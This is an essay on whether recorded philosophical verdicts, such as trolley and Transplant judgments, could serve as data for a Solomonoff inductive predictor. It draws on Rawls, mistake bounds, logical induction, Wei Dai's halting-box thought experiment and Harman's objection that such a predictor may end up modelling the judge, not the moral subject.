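# Philosophical Intuitions as Data for an Inductive Reasoner

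## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff set out in the 1960s. It predicts the next symbol in any sequence by weighing every explanation of the sequence that a computer program could express, giving more initial weight to those that need shorter programs. Its admirers treat it as a model of how an ideal scientist would learn from observations.

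Philosophers also reason from something like observations. They describe a case, ask whether the person in it acted wrongly or really knew what she claimed to know, and count it against a theory if the theory's answer seems plainly false. The proposal combines the two practices by recording people's philosophical verdicts in order, giving the record to a Solomonoff predictor, and treating the explanations that come to dominate its forecasts as philosophical theories, or at least as evidence for them.

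Nobody appears to have worked this proposal out in full. Its parts exist separately in the mathematical theory of prediction, the moral philosophy of the 1950s, and posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

### Intuitions and the cases that prompt them

In philosophy, an intuition is a state in which a claim seems true to someone who has not inferred it from other claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* gives as examples the claims that torturing a cat for fun is wrong and that no square could have five sides. It sets aside the hunches of experienced nurses and firefighters, who can sense that an infant has sepsis or how a fire will spread. Those hunches come from long practice with a particular kind of event and are about events of that kind.

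Philosophers disagree about what sort of state an intuition is. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some may be tendencies that incline us towards a belief without making us accept it. George Bealer took them to be a distinct kind of conscious episode, as when someone considers a law of logic that at first seems neither true nor false, and after a moment it just seems true. The main argument against Lewis comes from paradoxes, which are sets of claims that each seem true but cannot all be true. A person who works out which claim is false may find that it still seems true, much as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer after she has measured both. Timothy Williamson is not persuaded, and reports finding in himself only a conscious inclination to believe.

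The dispute affects how to record intuitions as data. If Lewis is right, a person who changes her mind has a new intuition, and the record should show it. If Bealer is right, how the case still strikes her may differ from what she now believes about it, and whoever keeps the record has to decide which to write down.

Philosophers use intuitions mostly through what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the method of cases. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will each die without a different organ, and a healthy visitor who has come for a check-up has organs that would save all five. Act utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if and only if it maximises well-being, implies that the surgeon should take the visitor's organs. This seems monstrous to most readers, and philosophers count that reaction against the theory. They also use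 the method well beyond ethics. Edmund Gettier imagined a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, yet he doesn't seem to know it, which is evidence against the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

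A considered judgment has to meet stricter conditions than an intuition. It is a verdict someone gives when she is well placed to judge: she knows the facts, is calm and unhurried, and has no stake in the answer.

### One hundred cases and a predictor

A small invented example makes the proposal concrete. A respondent reads 100 cases in which someone can rescue some people by harming others. For each case a clerk records the number of people harmed, the number rescued, whether the harm is the means of the rescue (as opposed to a side effect), and whether the victims consented. The clerk then adds her verdict, 1 for permissible and 0 for impermissible. Five of the entries might look like this:

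| Case | Harmed | Rescued | Harm is the means | Consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track | 1 | 5 | no | no | 1 |
| Transplant | 1 | 5 | yes | no | 0 |
| Taking part of a volunteer's liver for a sick child | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Steering a failing aircraft from a town towards a farmhouse | 2 | 200 | no | no | 1 |
| Diverting a flood from a farmhouse onto a village | 40 | 3 | no | no | 0 |

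Several candidate rules could explain the last column. One is that a rescue is permissible whenever it saves more people than it harms. This fits three of the five cases, but not Transplant or the liver. A second, longer rule adds that the harm must not be the means of the rescue, which fixes Transplant. A third, longer still, makes an exception for victims who consent, and it fits all five cases.

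Sequence prediction is the task of doing this one step at a time. A forecaster looks at the symbols so far, states a probability for the next one, sees what it is, and repeats. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, works with sequences of 0s and 1s and remarks that this set-up is very general, to the extent that one can code other learning problems into it. The clerk's table can be coded by writing its cases and verdicts row by row in binary, as one long string. Only the forecasts of the verdicts matter to the philosopher.

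Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an explainer in dialogue form, defines the method as sequence prediction by Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. The predictor starts with every hypothesis that a program could express, including strict rules such as the three above and looser ones on which the respondent follows a rule but occasionally slips. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight, which in the usual version halves with each extra binary digit in its program. After each verdict, Bayesian updating shifts weight towards the hypotheses that had given that verdict a high probability. A strict rule loses all its weight at its first wrong prediction, while a rule that allows for slips loses only some. The forecast for the next case is the weighted average of the remaining hypotheses' predictions.

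A program that lists the respondent's 100 verdicts in order fits them perfectly, but it is long, so it starts with very little weight. Countless other programs of about the same length agree with it on the first 60 verdicts and disagree on the 61st. The three-clause rule is much shorter, and if it keeps predicting well it will soon dominate. The weighting puts a number on the preference some philosophers have for a few principles over a long catalogue of exceptions.

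No computer can run Solomonoff's full method, since it would have to survey all programs, including those that never finish. Some advocates believe that the method solves the problem of induction, the question of what justifies us in projecting past patterns into the future. Sterkenburg contrasts this with a view common among Bayesians, that every learner starts from assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and he concludes that this is true of Solomonoff's method too.

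### Why the idea is tempting

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from a complaint that circulates on LessWrong, that philosophy lacks the idealised formal model of inquiry that science has. One example is a comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026. The post lays out Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it progresses through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. The commenter objected that Solomonoff induction formalises science and logic with set theory formalises mathematics, both imperfectly, while for philosophy there is "nothing even remotely like them". The commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand its nature so much less well.

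The position belongs to Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to the forum. The post's author attributed it to him in an earlier discussion of Williamson and thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely than Williamson to be right. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis points to the same gap, blaming slow progress in automating philosophy on a lack of formal definitions, and offers some.

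The proposal to predict intuitions would answer the complaint with less work. If philosophical verdicts are data, philosophy can use the formal model that science has instead of developing its own. It would also gain a check that it now seems to lack. Another commenter on the 2026 post observed that philosophers easily get stuck in wrong answers, since contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and philosophers get no corrective feedback from reality. Verdicts provide such feedback, at least in the sense that a theory can fail to predict them.

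A third commenter gave a reason to doubt that philosophy could borrow the method. Physicists and mathematicians can define their terms and start working, whereas philosophers have to study how we form categories in the first place. In the clerk's table, for example, someone decided that "harm is the means" deserved a column, a decision that took a good deal of moral philosophy. In principle, the clerk could instead give a Solomonoff predictor the full prose of each case and let it find the features that matter, but somebody would still have to choose the 100 cases.

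Years earlier, Wei Dai had raised a deeper worry in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), that an agent running on the universal prior (the starting weights in Solomonoff's method) would be highly intelligent but unable to notice that its own prior was mistaken. Dai was thinking about how to build an AI that would be safe for people. This seemed to him to require either solving most of the open problems in philosophy or understanding philosophy well enough to program a machine to do it, and he thought the second slightly easier. He was puzzled that humans can do philosophy at all, since evolution had no evident reason to equip our foraging ancestors for it. His example of progress was the theory of probability and decision, where people went from having no concept of probability to Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then to suspecting that both are wrong or incomplete. He argued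 that an agent running on the universal prior could never take that last step.

Suppose the stream contained several decades of decision theorists' verdicts. A Solomonoff predictor might well come to forecast, correctly, that they will reject the universal prior, while still using that prior to make the forecast. So a machine can predict a philosophical conclusion that it cannot draw itself. Its forecasts might be good enough for human readers, who can adopt the conclusion and act on it, but as a model of philosophical inquiry it leaves out the part that Wei Dai found mysterious.

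### Rawls's procedure

The closest precursor comes from moral philosophy, more than a decade before Solomonoff's landmark paper of 1964. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, his first published article, John Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests, and whether rational inquiry can establish that it is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* traces the article to his 1950 doctoral dissertation, in which he gave up the then-fashionable analysis of moral words and tried to characterise a general method of moral decision making. His model was inductive logic, the rules by which scientists weigh evidence. He thought that scientific findings are objective because they come from a reliable method, and that moral principles might be objective for the same reason.

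He began by choosing whose verdicts count. A competent moral judge has normal intelligence and knows the ordinary facts about the world. She reasons with an open mind, tries to allow for her own prejudices, and can imagine having interests she doesn't share. Her competence doesn't depend on her moral principles, because if it did, a theorist could choose only judges who agree with him.

Then he chose which of their verdicts count. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked into the facts and given each side a fair hearing, and must feel sure of the answer. Other competent judges, at other times and places, must have decided similar cases the same way. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. Finally, the judge must not have reached her verdict by consciously applying a principle. Without this last condition, the later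 test of principles would be circular, because a principle could pass by matching verdicts that judges had reached by applying it.

Rawls's test is very close to a predictive one. He called a set of principles an explication of these judgments if a competent person who applied the principles deliberately and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict on each. In the example of the 100 cases, someone would apply the three-clause rule to each row with the last column covered, then compare her answers with the respondent's.

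Rawls's method still differs greatly from the proposal. His principles must be ones a person can understand and apply, whereas a program that predicts verdicts may be unintelligible. He attached no weights to simplicity. He also denied that there is any mechanical method for discovering reasonable principles, and allowed that there might be no such principles. Solomonoff's method is a mechanical search through every program, though the search is impossible to carry out. Rawls also filtered his data severely. He excluded hypothetical cases, so none of the 100 in the example would qualify unless they had really happened. He required judges to agree, so his data contain none of the disagreements that a predictor could learn from.

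Reproducing the verdicts was only Rawls's first test of a principle. Competent judges should also be willing to accept the principle after open discussion, and it should help them with hard cases, where their intuitions are missing or conflict. Finally, when the principle conflicts with a considered judgment, the judges should sometimes come to feel, on reflection, that the judgment was mistaken. A predictor has no equivalent of this last test, because it gives a rule less weight whenever the rule disagrees with a verdict.

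Rawls later developed this mutual adjustment into the method of reflective equilibrium, which he named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases. When they conflict, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, until they fit together. The term refers to both the method and the state it ends in. Many moral philosophers regard the method as their standard procedure, which is a problem for any proposal that treats the judgments as fixed data.

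### What to predict, and what for

In 2010 a contributor to LessWrong argued, apparently without Rawls in mind, that our impulses to praise and condemn, our guilt and our abhorrence are evidence in ethics, as measurements of time and distance are in physics. Thought experiments about runaway trolleys and unwilling organ donors are the closest ethics gets to controlled experiments, because rival theories predict different reactions to them. Some reactions may be illusions, like optical illusions, but the contributor argued that ethicists should look for theories that predict future ethical intuitions. Anyone whose theory keeps failing to predict them should either have a very good explanation or be ready to change the theory, and should not merely patch it as geocentric astronomers did when they added epicycles.

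Several readers objected to the word "predict". One said that a moral theory is meant to answer the question "what should I do?", and that explaining why people have certain experiences is a job for psychology. Another saw no reason to fit an ethical theory to someone's future intuitions, since those would probably be inconsistent and exploitable. The author admitted to having misspoken and agreed that ethics is about what we should do, but added that our intuitions are the only information we have about this, so a theory still has to generalise from them.

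The argument depends heavily on that reply, which the author asserted more than argued for. The discussion turned to a known quirk, that people do not feel saving two children is twice as good as saving one. Some readers considered this an error that a good theory should correct, and the author asked what could show that it was one. When people misjudge a gamble, we can calculate how much money they would lose, but there is no such independent standard for the value of lives. This seems merely to restate the difficulty, though usefully, because a critic of an intuition now has to say where the correction comes from. If it comes from another intuition, such as one about consistency, the author's claim still stands.

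The exchange mixes three aims that the proposal has to keep separate. The first is only to predict verdicts, and success means predicting new verdicts accurately. The second is to systematise verdicts by finding a compact set of principles that a person could state, teach and apply. The third is to find out what is true, such as whether the surgeon really may not take the organs. If the respondent becomes stricter for a few cases after reading a gruesome one, a predictor does better by including that fact, but nobody would write it into a moral code. If the number of lives at stake matters more than she feels it does, the true theory will predict her verdicts worse than a false one that gives numbers as little weight as she does.

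There is a parallel choice about the input. The clerk could record raw intuitions, the respondent's first answers, and could collect thousands of them. Considered judgments screen out some obvious sources of error, but they take longer and come in smaller numbers, since the respondent has to be informed, calm and disinterested each time. The most attractive input for anyone who wants the truth is the idealised verdict, which a person or group would reach after a specified process of improved information and reflection. But nobody has a record of what the respondent would say at the end of an ideal inquiry, so a predictor of idealised verdicts would have to learn from other kinds of verdict, such as what she says today or after a week's thought.

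## What the mathematics of universal induction guarantees

A theorem limits the total error of forecasts made by Solomonoff's method. The limit rises with the number of bits needed to describe whatever produces the data. For a stream of philosophical verdicts, that number could be small, which would make the guarantee strong, or so large that the guarantee would be of little use.

### The mixture and its updates

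Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the starting weights from a state of complete indifference. Suppose that some program of at most ℓ bits produces the record, and we have no idea which. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so each gets the same weight, 2^−ℓ. A program that needs only k of those bits ignores the rest, which means that 2^(ℓ−k) of the strings behave exactly like it. Together they weigh 2^(ℓ−k) × 2^−ℓ, or 2^−k. The usual halving with each extra bit follows from this, although nobody put in a preference for short programs by hand. The probability of a record x is the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with x:

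M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

The sum counts each of those programs once, without its padding. M(x) is also the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips produces x. The predicted probability that the next verdict after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Every program in the sum is deterministic, but Rathmanner and Hutter report that the sum equals, up to a constant factor, a mixture that also includes probabilistic hypotheses.

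After each verdict, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis had given to that verdict, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose, for example, that the three rules for the clerk's table take 100, 110 and 120 bits and are the only hypotheses.

| Share of the weight | Rescue must save more than it harms | Also, harm must not be the means | Also, an exception for consent |
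|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| After the trolley | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| After Transplant | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| After the liver | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The trolley case does not change the rules' relative weights, since all three permit diverting the trolley. The predictor assigns 99.9% probability to the wrong verdict in Transplant and does the same in the liver case. After that it makes no more mistakes. The second rule's ten extra bits reduce its initial weight by a factor of about a thousand, but a single verdict removes that disadvantage.

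### A limit on mistakes

Now suppose that all the other programs are included again, and that the respondent follows a strict, unchanging rule whose shortest program is 200 bits long. Each program receives the cases as input, so it only has to describe how the verdicts depend on them.

Suppose the predictor always names the verdict with more weight. Whenever it is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong verdict held at least half the remaining weight, and they lose all of it. The total weight started at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^−m is left. But the true rule started with 2^−200 and never loses any, so the total can't fall below 2^−200 and the predictor can make at most 200 mistakes. If the record has 10,000 verdicts, the predictor gets at least 98% of them right, whatever order the cases come in.

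Sterkenburg proves a more general result, which needs no assumption about where the verdicts come from. It scores forecasts by log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and about 3.3 bits for 10%. On every possible record, the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any predictor inside it by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's starting weight, which is 200 bits for a 200-bit program. This is because the mixture's probability for a record is a sum of positive terms, one of which is that predictor's contribution, so the sum is at least as large as that contribution. The limit on mistakes follows, because a perfect rule has no penalty and each mistake adds at least 1 bit to the mixture's penalty.

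Solomonoff's own convergence theorem, from 1978, covers judges whose verdicts are partly a matter of chance. Write μ for the true process, which has to be one that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) for its description length in bits. At each verdict, take the difference between the mixture's forecast and the true probability, and square it. The theorem, as Rathmanner and Hutter state it, is that

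expected sum of squared differences < K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

and this holds however long the record gets. An endless series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge on the true probabilities. For a 200-bit process the limit is about 139, ignoring the constant. Spread over 10,000 verdicts, this allows a typical error of around 12 percentage points, and over a million verdicts around 1 point.

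These bounds all limit totals, but a philosopher often cares about a few contested cases. If the predictor makes 200 mistakes, all of them could fall among those cases. Rathmanner and Hutter have a bound for single forecasts when the record is deterministic, but it is weak unless the record is simple. Oddly, after a long run of 1s, the predictor assigns a slightly higher probability to a 0 if the length of the run is easy to describe. It assigns a higher probability to an exception after 1,000,000 verdicts than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

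### A judge who takes ten million bits to describe

Two hundred bits is about 25 typed characters. A moral rule could be that short only because the clerk had already reduced each case to four columns. A program that had to read the cases in prose and work out whether anybody consented would need to contain a lot of information about English and about people. A real respondent's verdicts also depend on her upbringing, her mood and what she read last week.

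Suppose, then, that the process behind her verdicts takes 10 million bits to describe, roughly the text of two novels. The theorem limits the predictor to about 10 million mistakes, but this is useless for a record of 10,000 verdicts, because the predictor could get every one wrong and still be within the limit.

The predictor may still do well, because the comparison with other predictors still holds. That comparison may be the more valuable result for philosophy. A 200-bit program with a rough moral rule and an allowance for exceptions might get nine verdicts in ten right. Its penalty over the whole record would be about 4,700 bits, so the mixture's would be at most about 4,900, compared with 10,000 for a predictor that answered 50% every time. The mixture can therefore benefit from a crude theory of the respondent long before it has enough data to predict her verdicts in detail.

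Other data can also lower the limit itself. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The limit on errors is near a million before the first copy, but hardly any errors remain after it, because a description that can refer back to the picture only has to add "repeat". In general, the limit on future errors depends on the length of the true process's description *given* everything observed so far, plus a small term for the length of the record. Background knowledge can lower the limit in the same way. One can supply it to the programs as an extra input or put it at the start of the sequence as if it were earlier data, and in theory the two methods work about equally well.

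The clerk could therefore put a large library before the verdicts, with novels, court judgments, psychology journals and other people's answers to similar cases. Most of the 10 million bits presumably describe things the respondent shares with everybody else, such as her language and knowledge of what hurts. If the library contained all of that, and only 2,000 bits were specific to her, the limit after the library would be around 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts. I made up both bit counts, and nobody knows the real ones.

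Data about the respondent herself, such as her letters or earlier verdicts, could shorten the description further, though a program that relies on them may be only a theory of her and not a theory of ethics. Past data help only as far as the future resembles the past. If she reads Kant after 5,000 verdicts and adopts a new rule, the description of the process has to include both the conversion and the new rule, and the first 5,000 verdicts may do little to shorten it. Hume objected that induction assumes that nature is uniform. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that their bound doesn't assume this, since it gets larger when the future differs from the past.

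### Verdicts that nobody gives

The guarantee covers only verdicts that eventually arrive. Rathmanner and Hutter count an observation as "future" if we learn of it later, even if the event happened long ago, so a verdict in an old diary would count once the clerk opened the diary. But philosophers often want to know about cases on which nobody will ever rule, for example because the description is too long for a person to take in or because the verdict is supposed to come after a thousand years of reflection.

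For example, one program might apply the three-clause rule to every case, while a second does the same but reverses the verdict when more than a trillion people are at stake. If no such case ever enters the record, the programs make identical predictions for every recorded case, and each update multiplies their weights by the same amount. If the second program is 30 bits longer, the first starts with about a billion times as much weight, and that ratio is exactly the same after 10,000 verdicts. The predictor will be very confident about the trillion-person case, but none of that confidence comes from the respondent.

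Rathmanner and Hutter also prove that the mixture can become practically certain that all ravens are black, a result that has been hard to get in other formal accounts of induction. Here, that means only that no non-black raven will appear in the sequence. By the same reasoning, the mixture could become practically certain that the record will never contain a verdict permitting the torture of a cat for fun. That is weaker than the claim that the respondent would condemn every such case if asked, and weaker still than the claim that such torture is always wrong.

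The clerk can narrow the gap by asking about more cases, which are easy to invent. This gives philosophy an advantage over astronomy, but inventing a case doesn't help if no one can judge it.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A rule about consent is short in a language with a built-in command for checking consent, but the same rule might take pages in another language. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other with a translator attached, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. Theorists often dismiss this difference as a constant. But if the translator takes 5,000 bits, the limit for our 200-bit rule rises to 5,200 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts, which is more than the 5,000 someone would expect to make by flipping a coin.

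Rathmanner and Hutter admit that it is hard to agree on which language is the natural one, and that for any short record one can design a language in which the predictor predicts any continuation one likes. They reply that the choice matters less as the record grows, and that a predictor can begin with all of scientific knowledge as its background, so in practice no record is short. Sterkenburg is less reassured. He points out that for any given record, one can then pick two languages so that the resulting versions of the method assign it probabilities that differ by as large a factor as one likes. There are also sequences on which two versions never come to agree.

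The reply seems fairly good for ordinary verdicts, since a 5,000-bit translator is small next to a billion-bit library. It doesn't help with cases that nobody judges, because a language that makes the trillion-person exception short will give that exception an advantage forever.

Sterkenburg also doubts that these theorems support Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. The derivation above used a fair coin, but a heavily biased coin yields the same family of predictors, except that weight no longer halves with each extra bit. The guarantee comes from giving every hypothesis in the mixture some weight, and he can't see what simplicity adds. Showing that the truth about ethics is probably compact therefore requires another argument.

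### Why no computer can run it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic that also applies here. Suppose the clerk has a computer program that forecasts verdicts, and the respondent gets a copy. Before each answer, she runs the program and gives whichever verdict it assigns the lower probability. A computer could carry out her procedure, yet the program never gives her actual answer more than a 50% chance. The same procedure works against any forecasting program, so no program can learn every pattern that a computer can produce. The Solomonoff predictor can learn them all, so it can't be a computer program.

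Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin got around part of the problem by admitting programs that may run forever without producing anything more. A computer can then approach the probability of a whole record from below, with estimates that never get worse. But a forecast is one such probability divided by another, and a computer cannot approach this ratio in the same way. Its estimates of the forecast still converge on the right value, but Sterkenburg stresses that a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and nobody can tell when to stop. If the clerk adopts a definite rule for stopping, the result is an ordinary program that a contrarian respondent can defeat.

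Rathmanner and Hutter think the method can still serve as a gold standard despite these problems. Perfect chess is out of reach too, since there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, but programs that search only part of the game tree beat world champions. Chemists likewise work with approximations to quantum electrodynamics. For induction, they recommend methods such as context tree weighting, which quickly averages over a large but restricted family of hypotheses.

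Sterkenburg thinks the comparison gives very little guidance. With a suitable choice of language and cut-off, *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. And none of them has the one property that made the ideal attractive, the ability to learn every computable pattern.

He also cites a dilemma due to Neth. Defenders answer the complaint about languages by saying that different versions of the method converge, and the complaint about uncomputability by saying that we can approximate it, but they can't give both answers at once. Convergence depends on every version giving some probability to whatever has some probability under the others. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation has a pattern it can never learn, and the pattern can differ from one approximation to another. So two clerks using different approximations could read the same verdicts forever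 and never agree.

Sterkenburg therefore advises researchers to ask which assumptions their method makes and where those assumptions hold. I think this is right, and it weakens the philosophical proposal less than one might expect, because the limit on mistakes doesn't require including all computable hypotheses. If a philosopher writes down 1,000 moral theories that give definite verdicts and weights them equally, an ordinary laptop can run the mixture, which will make at most 9 mistakes if one of the theories is always right. She is then explicitly assuming that one of the thousand is right, or close to it.

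### The aliens and their black box

The claim in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent with the universal prior could not notice the prior's mistakes goes back to a story on a mailing list. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagined aliens offering to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it is never wrong. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud runs on the universal prior, and it announces that the probability of such a box is zero, so the sample must have been right by luck.

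The AI is stuck because all of its hypotheses are programs, and no program behaves like the box on every question. The correct hypothesis therefore has zero weight, and Bayesian updating multiplies weights, so it stays at zero. The AI could start from more powerful machines that have a halting box built in, but Dai observed that the new prior would give zero probability to any box that solves the halting problem for *those* machines. He had earlier proposed measuring complexity by descriptions in set theory, which covers far more than programs do, but this fails when the box can decide the truth of every statement of set theory. The AI also can't come to doubt the prior itself, because its hypotheses are about what comes next in the sequence, not about whether its starting weights were wrong.

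Wei Dai later collected these arguments in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, under the heading "Apparent Unformalizability of 'Actual' Induction". One of them rests on Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, which defeats the set-theoretic version. Another adapts Berry's paradox. For any probability distribution over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which it gives a probability below some extremely small threshold. That number can be described in one sentence, so it is simple, and a distribution that favours simple things should have given it a higher probability.

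A commenter objected that the sentence gives us no way to compute the number, so for Solomonoff's purposes it isn't a description. The reply was that we can't be so sure physics will never allow a device that finds it. Another commenter thought that if the intuition and the mathematics conflict, we might have to give up the intuition. Wei Dai had allowed for this in 2005, when he listed a flawed intuition as one of three possible explanations.

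I think the best reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, after Dai (2009) put the problem to an online discussion group in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's distribution is meant to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, not to assume that the universe itself is computable. If the scientists who come to trust the box reason in a way that a computer could imitate, the mixture includes a program that imitates them, so by the comparison result above, the mixture's forecasts of the box's answers will soon be about as good as theirs.

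This means the AI can still forecast well, but Wei Dai was asking about beliefs. The scientists come to believe that the box solves the halting problem, and the AI never does, even if both would assign nearly the same probabilities to the box's next answer. Similarly, the truth about a philosophical question may lie outside a machine's initial hypotheses, however well the machine forecasts people's verdicts.

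### Judgments about necessary truths

Many philosophers think that the claims they argue about are necessary, meaning that if true, they couldn't have been false. This is a problem for a Bayesian, because the laws of probability give probability 1 to anything that holds in every possibility, and evidence can't change that. If N is necessary and E is the respondent's verdict that N, the probability of N given E is the probability of N and E together divided by the probability of E. Since N holds in every possibility, those two probabilities are equal, so the probability of N is 1 both before and after the verdict.

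People can't see every logical consequence of what they know, as a "logically omniscient" reasoner would. If a mathematician tells me that some 300-digit number is prime, I learn something, because I can't work it out in my head. A logically omniscient reasoner would already know that the number is prime, so it would learn only about the mathematician, such as whether she is reliable. Solomonoff's predictor is in nearly the same position, since the method assumes that it knows what every program will output.

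Some parts of philosophy can avoid this problem. Perhaps the reactions of Gettier's readers show what people mean by "know", which is a contingent fact about English that even a logically omniscient reasoner could learn. A philosopher who thinks that moral truths are necessary but not settled by logic and definitions can treat them as open possibilities and give them ordinary probabilities. The problem is worst for those who think philosophy resembles mathematics, in that the answers already follow from what we know but we are too slow to derive them.

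Such a reasoner needs probabilities for claims that it hasn't had time to work out. The discussion under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* includes an example, the question of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The answer may be impossible to prove, but programmers still have to decide whether to look for a fast method.

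In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues presented a theory of such probabilities based on a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Each day, a theorem prover produces more proofs. The traders are simple computer programs, each with its own strategy for betting based on past prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

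This condition makes the reasoner learn to trust mathematical patterns before they are proved, much as mathematicians do. Suppose that a long calculation has had an even result every day so far, that proving each result even takes months, and that the market still prices tomorrow's "the result is even" at 60 cents. A trader who has spotted the pattern will buy every day and collect a dollar whenever a proof comes in, making unlimited profits over time. To prevent this, the price has to rise towards a dollar well before each proof arrives. For a distant digit of pi, where no trader can find a pattern, the price of "it is a 7" stays near 10 cents. The condition also makes all the prices settle down over time and obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the condition, so a computer could run it in principle, though far too slowly to be useful.

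This formal model seems to offer what the philosopher wanted, since its judgments about necessary truths can be right or wrong before the truths are proved and can improve with experience. But all of the learning comes from traders who collect on their bets, and they collect because the theorem prover eventually settles the matter. Philosophy has no equivalent of the theorem prover, so no procedure eventually establishes, for example, that the surgeon may not take the visitor's organs.

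Proof settles some philosophical questions, such as whether a set of principles is consistent or whether a theory has a consequence its defenders would rather avoid. The market works as designed for these questions. One could settle the others by paying out according to what a panel of philosophers thinks after a week's discussion, but the prices would then be forecasts of the panel's opinion.

If nothing settles a sentence, the market will still give it a price that fits with the others. Once the prover has shown that act utilitarianism and the ban on taking the organs can't both be right, their two prices will end up adding to no more than a dollar. Which one gets the higher price depends on details of the algorithm, such as how much money each trader had at the start. One market could price the ban at 90 cents and another at 10, and no trader in either market would ever collect on it,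 because the ban is never settled.

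## Whether the best predictor describes the subject or the person judging

Suppose that after several thousand verdicts, one program in the clerk's predictor holds nearly all the weight and forecasts the respondent's next answer almost perfectly. A philosopher who examines the program for a theory of when a rescuer may harm people might instead find a theory of the respondent, including what her parents punished, which descriptions disgust her, and how careless she gets by the fortieth case. Such a program could be the shortest one that reproduces the record without implying anything about what rescuers may do. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't obviously help, since the predictor might only model the respondent more accurately.

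### The proton and the cat

Gilbert Harman gave the best-known version of this objection. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he asked whether anyone can test moral principles the way scientists test theirs.

Harman conceded at the start that a person who rounds a corner and sees children pour gasoline on a cat and light it can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Her reaction depends on moral views she already holds, but Harman didn't count that against it, because she also needs many beliefs about children, cats and gasoline to see what is happening. He also agreed that judgments about cases can count against a principle. His example was a version of Transplant in which the healthy patient is in Room 306.

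The difference he found lies in what explains people's observations. A physicist watching a cloud chamber sees a vapour trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." His training and expectations help explain why he had that thought, but it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail. If his training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton, and so no evidence for his theory.

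To explain why the witness thinks "That's wrong," we suppose that children really are burning a cat in front of her and that she has a moral sensibility that condemns such things. Harman saw no reason to suppose anything further. Whether the act really is wrong seems irrelevant to why she thought so. He considered one apparent exception, in which the children burn the cat because it is wrong, and replied that their *belief* that it is wrong would explain their act just as well.

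The argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "observation", which can mean what the witness observes (that the act is wrong) or the event of her thinking so. A principle against causing needless suffering may explain why the act is wrong, but according to Harman it doesn't explain why she thought so. *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions* (Pust 2001) draws the same distinction for intuitions, between the "intuited" (the claim that seems true) and the "intuiting" (the event of its seeming true to someone). The clerk's table is a list of intuitings. Each row records the respondent's answer to a case, 0 or 1, and a program gains weight by predicting those answers.

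Harman left open whether anything is right or wrong. We accept facts about the average American, even though they don't directly explain anyone's observations, because we can define them in terms of facts about particular Americans. Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts about interests or social roles. But nobody had a precise reduction, so he thought we should take seriously the view that there are no moral facts.

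The problem also arises in metaphysics, where Pust showed that the epistemologist Alvin Goldman had used much the same argument against intuitions. For example, people intuit that an object stays the same object through gradual change. Goldman suggested that the mind has rules for grouping things into continuous wholes, much as the eye does, and that these rules could explain the intuition whether or not it is true. Likewise, our tendency to sort things into two classes without degrees could explain why we get confused about how many grains make a heap.

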